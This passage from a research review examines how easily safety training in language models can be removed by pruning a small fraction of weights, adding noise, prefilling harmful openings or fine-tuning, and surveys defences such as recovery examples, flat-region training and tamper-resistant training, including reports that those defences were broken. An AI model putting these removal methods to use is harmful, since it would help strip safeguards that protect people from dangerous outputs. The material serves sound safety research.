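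### The "unsafe tickets" study

A second team, Si, Li and colleagues (2026), reached a similar result in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* with a different score and mostly different models. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do its job alone. They suggest that chat models also contain subnetworks for unsafe behaviour, left over from pretraining.

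The method scores weights without using gradients. It computes a Wanda score for each weight on the model's own unsafe responses and divides it by the same score on its safe responses, so a weight ranks high if it is much more active in unsafe text. It then deletes a tenth of the weights in one matrix at a time, recomputes the scores after each deletion, and stops once 3% of the model's weights are gone. A search compares several orders of deletion and keeps those that make unsafe responses less probable and safe responses more probable.

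| Model | Unsafe responses | Harmless prompts refused | Quality of ordinary answers (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma (7B) | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Llama 3 (8B), fine-tuned | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

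The choice and order of deletions matter. Deleting 3% evenly in a single pass left the smallest Mistral model with 11.2% unsafe responses and reduced its quality score to 2.70. The searched deletion also reduced the success rates of four kinds of jailbreak against the model from 46–54% to 1–22%.

This independently supports part of the claim, that deleting selected weights can make a model safer while leaving it usable. It is weaker evidence that the ability to give harmful answers is separable. After the deletion, the smallest Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, and the openings of refusals became more probable. Si and colleagues report no test with refusals disabled, so their deletion may work mainly by making the model refuse, as deletion did in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning. Most of their models also started with weak safety training, which left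 plenty of room for improvement.

In all three Mistral models, the search took weights from only two kinds of matrix, the last in the attention layer and the last in the MLP. Karamat and Chamon found refusals most sensitive to deletion in that same MLP matrix, so it may matter for both refusing and complying.

### Why the fraction is so much smaller than 3%

A deletion of 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights is 3,000 to 6,000 times smaller than the well-known 3%. The smaller deletion ends compliance with harmful requests and the larger one ends refusals, but this difference can't be the main reason for the gap, because Orgad and colleagues also found a tiny deletion that ends refusals. On the same models, the method of Wei and colleagues deleted about 2,600 times as many weights. Both deletions cut Llama's refusal rate from 85% to 11% or less, and the smaller Qwen's from 100% to 19% or less.

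Most of the gap must therefore come from how researchers choose the weights. Orgad and colleagues don't measure which differences in method matter most, so what follows is inference. Ignoring the sign of each weight's effect is one likely cause. If 60% of the selected weights support a behaviour and 40% oppose it, deleting them all achieves only a fifth of what deleting the same number of supporting weights would, assuming equal effects. But the sign doesn't explain the whole gap. When Orgad and colleagues computed the signed score on recorded refusals, deleting the selected weights did not remove refusals properly, and they had to change the calibration texts as well.

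The larger deletion also includes many unnecessary weights. Applying it to 5 of Llama's 32 layers ended refusals just as well as applying it to all of them. If the deleted weights are spread fairly evenly over the layers, this restriction alone reduces the fraction deleted about sixfold, and eight- or ninefold in the Qwen models. Ranking weights within rows also makes the deletion larger than necessary. In a row of 4,096 weights, 0.0005% is a fiftieth of one weight, so a deletion that small has to skip most rows. Wei and colleagues ranked every row separately and tried no cut-off below 0.1%, so they were unlikely to find such a small deletion.

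The two deletions that end Llama's refusals remove almost entirely different weights (the overlap is 0.02%), so the fraction of weights removed in either one cannot be the share of the model that "holds" refusal.

Deletions meant to stop harmful answers also have more ways to succeed than deletions meant to remove refusals. A model that no longer refuses must still write a fluent, detailed answer to score high on StrongREJECT, while one that can no longer comply scores low whether it declines, loops or repeats a single letter. Even with equally good methods, it would therefore probably take fewer deletions to stop harmful answers than to remove refusals.

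## Weak alignment, or what all post-training looks like

Small edits can remove refusals from a chat model. One explanation is that safety training itself is superficial, teaching the model to open with an apology and changing little else. Another is that developers teach refusal late and with little data. Anything they taught that way would be a small change to the weights, and just as easy to remove.

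Testing a harmless habit could show whether safety training is unusually shallow or all post-training is like this. Suppose developers trained a model to answer in bullet points, using as many examples as they used for refusals. If safety training is unusually shallow, the bullet points should survive deleting as many weights as it takes to end refusals. If all post-training is similarly shallow, they should disappear at about the same point as refusals. Better safety training could fix a flaw specific to safety, but a weakness of all late training would call for teaching refusal earlier or for longer.

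*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, collects evidence for the shallow reading. In one set of experiments, refusal depended disproportionately on the first few tokens of the response, and forcing the response to begin with agreement weakened refusal. The survey limits this finding to the models and attacks tested. Refusal may not be unusual in this respect, since the first few tokens also commit a response to being in French or in a numbered list.

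### Fine-tuning as a removable wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning in small models with simple, known abilities. They pretrained a model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the examples asked about the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count the letter *b*, on strings in which *b* often or always occurred exactly once more than *a*. On those strings, the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

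Fine-tuning seems to have made only a thin addition to the model's old ability, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a, and the ability to count b declined correspondingly.

Counting letters has nothing to do with safety, so this result supports the view that weak alignment is just what post-training looks like in general. But the strings contained a shortcut that made a wrapper the easy solution. The result also depended on a small learning rate and on pretraining that had barely covered the new task. Refusal may well resemble this case, since a model that refuses can usually still write the answer, but the experiment didn't test refusal.

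A second experiment used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on twists again. The most effective of three fine-tuning recipes reduced twists to 12% of stories, and 30 steps of retraining brought them back to 56%. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% in 30 steps. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories. The loss curves are better evidence, and they show that the fine-tuned models' loss on stories with twists dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

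### Bypassing toxic text

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) traced what direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes inside GPT-2 medium, an older 24-layer model. They first found vectors in its MLP matrices that promote insults and obscenities when active. They then trained the model on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

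The vectors that promote toxic words were still there, almost unchanged. All the model's parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to an offset that kept the model's internal state away from the region that activates those vectors.

To undo the training, Lee and colleagues made seven of the vectors that detect this region ten times as long. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, and perplexity hardly changed. The seven vectors contain 7,168 weights, roughly 0.002% of the model.

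Avoiding toxic language is also a safety behaviour, though not refusal, so this experiment can't show that harmless habits are equally easy to remove. It does show that a small edit can reverse the effect of a widespread training change. DPO changed the whole model slightly, and editing a few thousand weights cancelled the effect. Lee and colleagues suspect the changes were diffuse because DPO penalises departures from the original model's behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, which might explain why Jain and colleagues found a localised wrapper instead.

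### How many weights post-training changes

The generic reading assumes that post-training changes a model only slightly. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* by comparing published models before and after a stage of training. They count DPO as a form of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training stage | Weights unchanged |
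|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8B) | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 (70B) | DPO | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek Math (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 86.0% |
| Several models | Supervised fine-tuning | 6% to 15% |

Training on mathematics and reasoning, like preference training, left most weights unchanged, so sparse updates are not specific to safety. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run but trained only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model, with no weight differing by more than 0.0001.

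How many weights change seems to depend more on the training data than on the method. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own accepted answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only 7.7% unchanged. Learning from text that the model would probably have written itself takes little adjustment.

Some of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so a much smaller change is rounded away. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights before and after single updates in reinforcement learning. On average, over 99% of the full-precision weights changed, but only about 0.6% of the bfloat16 copies did. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*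 (2026) explains that when the training software keeps a full-precision copy, the small changes can add up over many steps until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 weights.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer models with a test designed for bfloat16. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8%. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. A count of unchanged weights therefore depends on the number format and the training settings as well as on what the model learned.

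Zhu and colleagues found a pattern that rounding alone can't explain. They compared five models trained from the same starting weights by reinforcement learning, with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The starting model seems to influence which weights change, whatever the model is being taught. This fits the generic reading, but the training data were mostly mathematics and code, not refusals.

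Supervised fine-tuning already teaches the model to refuse, yet it changes nearly every weight. If late training is a small change, it must be small in some sense other than the number of weights it changes.

### Does a small update mean a small removable set?

One such sense is how few numbers it takes to specify the update. Suppose θ₀ is the full list of pretrained weights and z is a short list of trainable numbers. A fixed random matrix P spreads z over the whole model:

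θ = θ₀ + Pz

Training adjusts only z, though this can change nearly every weight. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) used this method on RoBERTa, an earlier language model. With 200 trainable numbers, RoBERTa reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a Qwen 2.5 model, which then solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems. This worked only with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

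Harmless skills can therefore need only tiny updates too, presumably because pretraining has already supplied most of the ability. But deleting a few weights wouldn't necessarily remove those skills, because a 13-number update spread over billions of weights leaves no small set to delete.

Fine-tuning changes can also be highly redundant. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) describes a method that undoes a random 90% or even 99% of the changes supervised fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, then multiplies the remaining changes by 10 or 100, respectively, to compensate. The models performed about as well as they did with all the changes in place.

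Pruning is also different from undoing training. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.501, undoing the change subtracts 0.001, while pruning subtracts the whole 0.501, most of which came from pretraining. The weights whose removal ends refusals could therefore be ones that refusal relies on but safety training hardly changed, such as weights used to recognise crime.

So the small size of the update isn't enough to support the generic reading. A more plausible version is that late training reuses existing abilities and adds a link between them, such as "if the request is harmful, apologise". An edit that breaks the link would then restore the old behaviour, however many weights training changed to create it. This would fit Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that helpful and harmful fine-tuning share directions.

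### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why behaviours trained on less data should revert first. It treats a language model as a text compressor. An efficient code gives common texts short codewords, so a text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A text with probability one half takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress them.

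The theory involves three datasets. D₁ is the large pretraining set, D₂ is the much smaller alignment set, and D₃ is a still smaller set from later fine-tuning. A model of limited size can't fit all of them perfectly, and it compresses the whole collection best by favouring the largest. Ji and colleagues derive that, as D₃ grows,

change in compression of D₂ ≈ k × change in compression of D₁, where k = size of D₁ / size of D₂

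up to a constant factor. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression of the alignment data should change roughly 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, the weaker spring stretches further, and here the size of the dataset plays the part of the spring's stiffness.

This argument isn't specific to safety, so it is a version of the generic reading. But the theorem concerns a model trained on all three datasets together, so only the amount of data matters, not its order. The theorem therefore explains why behaviour taught with little data might be fragile, but not why behaviour taught late would be.

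The same assumption makes the theorem a poor account of fine-tuning attacks. If developers added ten harmful examples to thousands of safety examples and trained on them together, probably very little would change. Ten examples can end a model's refusals because attackers fine-tune on them alone. The theorem also gives only the ratio between two changes, so both could be negligible. Ji and colleagues name their assumption about how probability is distributed over responses as the theory's main limitation.

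Their experiments are more useful here because they include harmless behaviour. In one, they fine-tuned three Llama base models on successive thirds of a dataset and saved a copy after each third. Training later copies on the responses of earlier ones then gave a lower loss than training earlier copies on the responses of later ones. This held in all 27 comparisons, which covered everyday instructions and truthful answers as well as safety. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The lower loss might also mean only that the earlier copies wrote more predictable text.

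The other experiment trained a Llama 2 and a Gemma model on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were safe and unsafe responses in the safety test, and favourable and unfavourable film reviews in a harmless comparison. In both, models with more positive training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower. The effect was stronger in larger models and, as the theory predicts, in models with more pretraining data.

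This is the study's most direct evidence that reversion is common to post-training in general, since a cheerful tone reverted in much the same way as safe behaviour. It fits the spring analogy less well, because models trained on more positive data should act like stiffer springs and change less, but they changed more.

### Tests on harmless habits

Reversing a habit by further training differs from deleting it. The SNIP or Wanda set difference selects weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers. No published study seems to have applied it to a harmless post-trained habit, such as a format, a style or a reply language. Orgad and colleagues tried to delete factual knowledge with a related method, but models learn most facts in pretraining.

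In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) applied one scoring method to eight behaviours across 13 models. To score neurons for refusal, they swapped neighbouring letters in a request's harmful keywords and measured how much each MLP neuron's activity changed. They then multiplied this change by how strongly the neuron favours the opening words of a refusal over those of a compliant answer. For other behaviours, they used other pairs of prompts and opening words, such as English and Chinese ones for the choice of language.

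Refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) depended on small groups of neurons in some models. In one small Qwen model, deleting 20 neurons reduced the share of questions on which it gave in to a user's pressure from 36.7% to zero, though the test had only 30 questions. Mathematics, coding, factual recall and the choice of language did not depend on such small groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that a behaviour comes to depend on a few neurons when post-training works against a tendency from pretraining.

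Sycophancy isn't refusal, so its concentration gives the generic reading some support. The contrast with mathematics and language doesn't favour either reading, because models learn those abilities mainly in pretraining, and both readings are consistent with such abilities being hard to remove. In the refusal experiment, deleting the top 50 neurons changed the form of 80% of responses to 520 AdvBench requests, but only three responses were harmful, and all three had disclaimers. The neurons therefore controlled how the model refused rather than whether it refused. A phrase-matching judge could have mistaken some of the new wording for compliance.

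Ordinary pruning, which doesn't target any behaviour, gives a rougher comparison. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) removed MLP neurons from the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 models according to the range of their weights. The chat model's score for following instructions fell by 22.7 points to 13.7%, the same as the pruned base model's, so it had lost everything post-training had added on that test. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) found that following instructions was the first ability to decline under pruning and the one that retraining afterwards helped most.

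The generic reading predicts this for a useful, harmless product of post-training. But neither result comes from comparing instruction-following with refusal in the same model, and following instructions is a much broader ability than refusing harmful ones.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

A fair test would be to train several habits into one base model in the same way and then try to delete each one. Each habit should apply to only one kind of request, so that the model has to recognise the request before it acts, as it does with harmful requests.

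| Habit | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Decline harmful requests | The behaviour in question |
| Decline questions about gardening | Same form of response, but no harm involved |
| Answer cooking questions in numbered lists | A format, with no refusal |
| Answer questions about sport in French | A language, with no refusal |

All four habits would need the same number of examples and the same training method, with the examples mixed together so that no habit is trained later than the others. The base model should show little sign of any of them, which rules out the Qwen base models that already refuse many harmful requests. Researchers would also have to match the strength of each habit, for example by comparing the log-odds of its opening words, because a habit that is only slightly more likely than the alternative will fail first under almost any edit.

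For each habit, they would then score the weights with the same attribution method, protect the same ordinary abilities and delete the same number of weights. They would compare the share of each habit that remains, after subtracting how often the base model shows it.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) give a useful example of how to design the controls in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They made chat models refuse more by deleting selected rows of their weight matrices. Deleting the same number of random rows from each layer did not work, so the effect depended on which rows were deleted and not just on their depth. Two attribution methods selected largely different sets of rows, and deleting either set produced refusals, which is a good reason to repeat the comparison with more than one method.

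Researchers should judge the methods by how deletion changes behaviour, not by how consistently they select weights. In a test of general language ability, Eswar and colleagues found that a row-by-row version of Wanda gave almost identical rankings with 8 and with 128 calibration samples. Yet deleting the 30% of rows it ranked least important raised perplexity to about 360,000, compared with only 98 when a gradient-based method with less stable rankings chose the rows.

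Deleting the selected weights tests whether a habit depends on them. Grafting, as *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) defines it, copies the fine-tuned values of the selected weights into the pretrained model and leaves the rest unchanged. This would test whether the training changes in those weights are enough to produce the habit. If deletion ends a habit but grafting the same weights doesn't create it, the habit probably also depends on changes to other weights.

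If all four habits disappear at about the same sparsity fraction, the generic reading is right, at least for habits taught this way. If refusals of harmful requests disappear well before the rest, including the gardening refusals, something about safety training makes it unusually weak. If both kinds of refusal fail early while the lists and the French survive, the weakness is in refusing generally. Researchers should also check whether deleting the weights for gardening refusals ends refusals of harmful requests too. If it does, those weights support refusing in general, not safety in particular.

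A second round of experiments could vary the amount of data and its timing separately, for instance by moving the same examples into the last part of pretraining. If the compression argument is right, only the amount should matter. If seeing the examples earlier makes refusal more robust, then teaching refusal late is part of the problem.

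## Whether more or different safety training makes safety harder to remove

Developers who want refusals to survive edits to the weights could give a model more safety training or a different kind. The two are easy to confuse because most new methods also add examples or training steps. The clearest evidence comes from training the same model in two ways and then making the same edit to both versions.

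### Comparing finished models

Llama 3 has the highest of Peng and colleagues' published VISAGE scores, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Better safety training might explain that order, but the models also differ in pretraining data, architecture and system prompt. With no system prompt, Llama 3 and Llama 2 score almost the same.

Llama 2 and Vicuna make a better comparison because both started from the same base model. Meta gave Llama 2 extensive safety training, while Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on user-shared conversations. Llama 2 scores 7.1 points higher when neither model has a system prompt and 3.7 points higher when both use Llama 2's system prompt. This favours the heavier safety training, but only weakly, since Vicuna's own score differs by 4.1 points between two of the published tables. The two models also differ in both the amount and the kind of training.

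In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what safety training changes inside a model. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma base models on chat conversations, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make them less harmful. They kept the original weights fixed and learned one multiplier for each MLP neuron, so they could compare the same neuron before and after DPO. They measured how much each neuron changed by the root-mean-square difference in its activity.

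In Llama 2, only 876 of 341,248 neurons, or 0.26%, had a change score above 0.1. When the researchers copied the activity of the 20,000 most changed neurons into the model that had not had DPO, it gained over 90% of the safety that DPO had added. Copying the activity of 20,000 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The most changed neurons overlapped by more than 95% across five training runs with different random seeds. About 15,000 of them were also among the most changed neurons in a model trained to be helpful, and copying their activity from the helpful model into the safe one made the safe model more helpful but less safe.

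The distribution of change scores had a longer tail in the models that the researchers judged safer. Its skewness, which measures how far the tail stretches, was 7.0 in Llama 2, 7.2 in Mistral and 19.9 in Gemma. The researchers suggest that better safety may come from more neurons changing strongly, but leave the question to future work. The pattern doesn't fully hold even across these three models, because Mistral was clearly the least safe on HarmBench requests but had a slightly longer tail than Llama 2. Skewness also rises when a few neurons change far more than the rest, which would mean that safety was more concentrated. The researchers didn't delete these neurons or disturb the weights, so the study doesn't show whether a longer tail makes refusals harder to remove.

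### More of the same training

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, come closer to testing whether the amount of training matters. They gave two finished chat models 100 more steps of supervised safety training on 800 examples, then added random noise to all the weights. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

| Model | ASR, no noise | ASR, with noise | Rise (points) |
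|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), original | 8.3% | 22.3% | 14.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B), 100 more steps | 5.7% | 10.7% | 5.0 |
| Qwen 2 (7B), original | 30.7% | 39.0% | 8.3 |
| Qwen 2 (7B), 100 more steps | 9.3% | 25.2% | 15.9 |

Both models were safer after the extra training, with and without noise. But noise reduced refusals less than before in Llama 3 and about twice as much as before in Qwen 2. The increase in Qwen 2 may be because the original model refused less often, so it had fewer refusals to lose. A phrase-matching judge showed the same pattern, while HarmBench's own classifier showed much smaller changes. The training slightly lowered average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks, from 67.8% to 66.5% in Llama 3 and from 68.4% to 68.0% in Qwen 2.

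Some of the rise may come from damaged text, since this much noise more than doubled each model's perplexity, and Llama Guard flagged 72% of the responses from a Qwen copy that severe rounding had reduced to gibberish. The original Llama 3's ASR rose with each increase in noise, from 8.3% to 11.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%, with no flat stretch. This curve may look less like a basin because HarmBench requests vary more than AdvBench ones.

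More safety examples don't necessarily make safety harder to remove. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, models with more safe training lost their safety faster when later trained on unsafe responses. That experiment tested reversal by further training, not by deleting weights or adding noise to them. Comparing the OLMo 3 copies doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because each later copy had received more training of every kind.

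These results don't establish how the sparsity fraction or the basin width varies with the amount of safety training. Apart from the original models, Liu, Wu and colleagues tested only 100 and 110 steps of ordinary safety training, and Ji and colleagues used a different measure of fragility. Measuring the relationship would require training several copies of one base model on different numbers of refusals, then applying the same deletions and random moves to all of them. The experiment would also have to separate the number of examples from the number of passes through them, because repeating a few refusals many times could produce overfitting instead of robustness.

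### Training that seeks flat regions

Instead of adding more ordinary training, developers can train a model to stay safe when its weights move. The idea is to find a flat region of the loss, where small moves in any direction make little difference. Liu, Wu and colleagues tried this with zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates the gradient without a backward pass. It draws a random direction v, moves the weights a small distance β both ways along it, and compares the two losses:

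estimated gradient = v × [loss(θ + βv) − loss(θ − βv)] / 2β

Averaged over many random directions, this points towards a lower average loss around the model, not just at the model itself. The researchers also prove that, if ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, one sufficiently small step of this kind is expected to narrow the gap between the loss with noise and the loss without it. A hundred steps of ordinary training probably don't reach such a point, so the theorem may not apply to their models.

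They added ten zeroth-order steps after the 100 ordinary ones. At the noise level in the table, Llama 3's ASR was exactly the same with and without the extra steps for each of the three judges. Updating only the four layers most sensitive to disturbance moved the ASR by about a point, down for two judges and up for the third. The steps probably had so little effect because ten of them try at most 80 random directions in a space of 8 billion dimensions, and together these cover only about a ten-thousandth of the length of any particular direction. Perplexity was also unchanged to three decimal places, so the steps did no measurable harm but barely altered the model.

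Results were better after the weights were rounded to 4 bits, where the ten steps cut the ASR from 8.3% to 5.7%, as measured with Llama Guard. The version that targeted sensitive layers cut it only to 7.3%. These gains are small and uneven, so they are weak evidence that the method found a flatter region.

SNIP pointed to four middle layers of Llama 3 and Wanda to the last four, while the layers most sensitive to noise were spread across the middle and end. The scores researchers use to choose which weights to delete therefore don't reliably show where random changes damage safety most, and training that protects against one kind of edit may not protect against the other.

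*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) describes ShaPO, a method that guards against the worst small change to the weights instead of the average one. Every few steps, it finds the direction in which the alignment loss rises fastest, moves the weights a short way along it, computes the training update there and applies that update to the original weights. It searches only among weights that matter for safety, which should limit the harm to other abilities. Guarding against the worst change seems to suit fine-tuning and deliberate attacks better than training against random noise, which almost never moves the weights in a harmful direction. However, the theory behind ShaPO is an approximation for short moves, so it doesn't predict what happens after a move long enough to reach the wall of a basin.

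### Refusals that reach further into the response

A different proposal is to change which parts of a response the safety training affects. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the Llama 2 and Gemma chat models differ from their base models mainly in the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response to a harmful request. They call this shallow safety alignment, where "shallow" refers to the position in the response, not to the layer of the network or the number of weights.

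The probability of a harmful response is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the model will almost never write the response on its own, but anyone who supplies the first token will get the rest 90% of the time. Shallow training lowers only the first probability. Even base models look safe when their responses begin with a refusal. When the researchers started the Llama 2 base model's responses with an apology and a statement that it could not help, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

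Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful response. Human annotators don't write responses that begin with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful beginning, so the reward model can't penalise it for continuing one.

Shallowness may also help explain why fine-tuning removes safety behaviour so quickly. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the gradients were largest for the opening tokens. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

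To make the alignment deeper, they wrote 256 "safety recovery" examples. In half of the training samples, the response starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. The rest are plain refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on these and, to preserve its usefulness, on ordinary instructions with the model's own earlier answers.

| Test | ASR, original Llama 2 | ASR, with recovery examples |
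|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuned to answer when a trigger phrase appears | 90.9% | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuned on harmless summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |

Llama 2's win rate against the responses of an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The safety gains are large when an attacker only supplies the opening of the reply, but much smaller when the attacker retrains the weights.

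On harmless summaries, a routine training setting did nearly as much as the recovery examples. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps cut the original model's ASR on that test from 23.4% to 3.8%. The same setting made no difference to fine-tuning on harmful examples. The original model also had none of the extra safety training, so comparing it with the model trained on recovery examples can't show whether the amount or the kind of training mattered. A third model, trained on the same number of additional plain refusals, would separate the two effects.

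A second experiment supports the claim that the opening tokens matter most. The researchers changed the fine-tuning loss to discourage large shifts in the probabilities of the first five tokens, while barely restricting later ones. After training on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. Accuracy on school mathematics was also lower, at 37.4% compared with 41.7%. The modified loss could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but someone with their own copy of the weights can use the ordinary loss.

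The order of training may also affect depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that introduces the training data in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of the response and was more robust when attackers supplied the opening of the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests why deeper refusal might be fairly easy to teach. Far into a harmful response, a model's internal state still contains a clear signal that the content is harmful, so training may only need to connect that signal to a refusal. Researchers can read the signal by inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn.

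None of these tests of depth deletes weights or adds noise to them. A refusal that can begin at any point in a response might depend on more weights than one that can begin only at the start, or it might use the same few weights more often. Running the set-difference deletion on Llama 2 trained with and without the recovery examples would show which is true.

### Training against simulated attacks

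The most direct approach is to attack the model during training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR (tampering attack resistance). At each update, they fine-tune a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measure how unsafe the copy has become. They then change the original weights to make the attacked copy safer. The quantity they minimise is

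λ₁ × average safety loss after the attacks + λ₂ × loss on ordinary text

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the attacked copy would take too much computation, so they compute the gradient at the copy's weights and apply it to the original.

TAR made refusals only modestly harder to remove. Across five kinds of fine-tuning attack, the average attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench was 63.9% for Llama 3 with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, a large loss for a model that still complied with most harmful requests after an attack. TAR did much better at its main task of keeping models from relearning dangerous technical knowledge, which is a different kind of safety from refusing.

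Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then tested whether such defences hold up. They examined TAR's version for dangerous knowledge, because they considered its reported gain for refusals "only marginal", and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which trains a model's internal response to harmful text towards random noise. In RepNoise's original evaluation, the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They used the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the fine-tuning data. Trying different random orders was enough to make RepNoise fail, and trying different random seeds also defeated TAR. Small changes to the training software, attack settings or prompt format could also change the results drastically.

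A later paper, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), also reports that TAR remains vulnerable, as does SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire on the attacker. A defence trained against particular attacks may block only those and fail against slightly different ones, so evidence of its robustness is only as convincing as the range of attacks used to test it.

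That range has mostly covered fine-tuning. The TAR and RepNoise papers do not claim that either method withstands pruning, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run their own models can often get past safeguards more easily by manipulating prompts or internal representations. Dashtbani's training is the most relevant to the sparsity fraction. It made refusals much more robust to pruning by rebuilding them without the most safety-critical neurons. The training and the test used the same kind of edit, so the result is good evidence that developers can raise the number of weights an attacker must delete, but fine-tuning could still remove the rebuilt refusals.

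## Whether safety learned in pretraining is harder to strip out

All of these methods start from a model that has finished pretraining. Developers could instead teach safety during pretraining, while the model is still learning grammar and facts. According to the entanglement hypothesis, if the model then uses the same weights for safety as for everything else, nobody can remove its refusals without damaging its other abilities.

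In Llama 2, about half of the top safety weights were also top utility weights, and deleting the other half ended most refusals. If the overlap had been 95%, there would have been only a tenth as many unshared safety weights to delete, perhaps too few to end refusals. An attacker would then have to delete shared weights too, and accept a less capable model.

A model that learns two things at the same time may still store them in different weights. Orgad and colleagues removed most of the Qwen base models' ability to give harmful answers by deleting a tiny fraction of the weights, even though these models may have seen examples of alignment in pretraining. This ability is different from refusal, but the result suggests that safety-relevant behaviour can be easy to isolate even when a model sees safety data early.

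Researchers have changed the pretraining data in three ways: removing dangerous material, adding text that marks or explains what is harmful, and adding text about AI systems that behave well. They have mostly tested whether the effects survive fine-tuning, and less often whether they survive deleting weights or adding noise to them.

### Marking and rewriting harmful text

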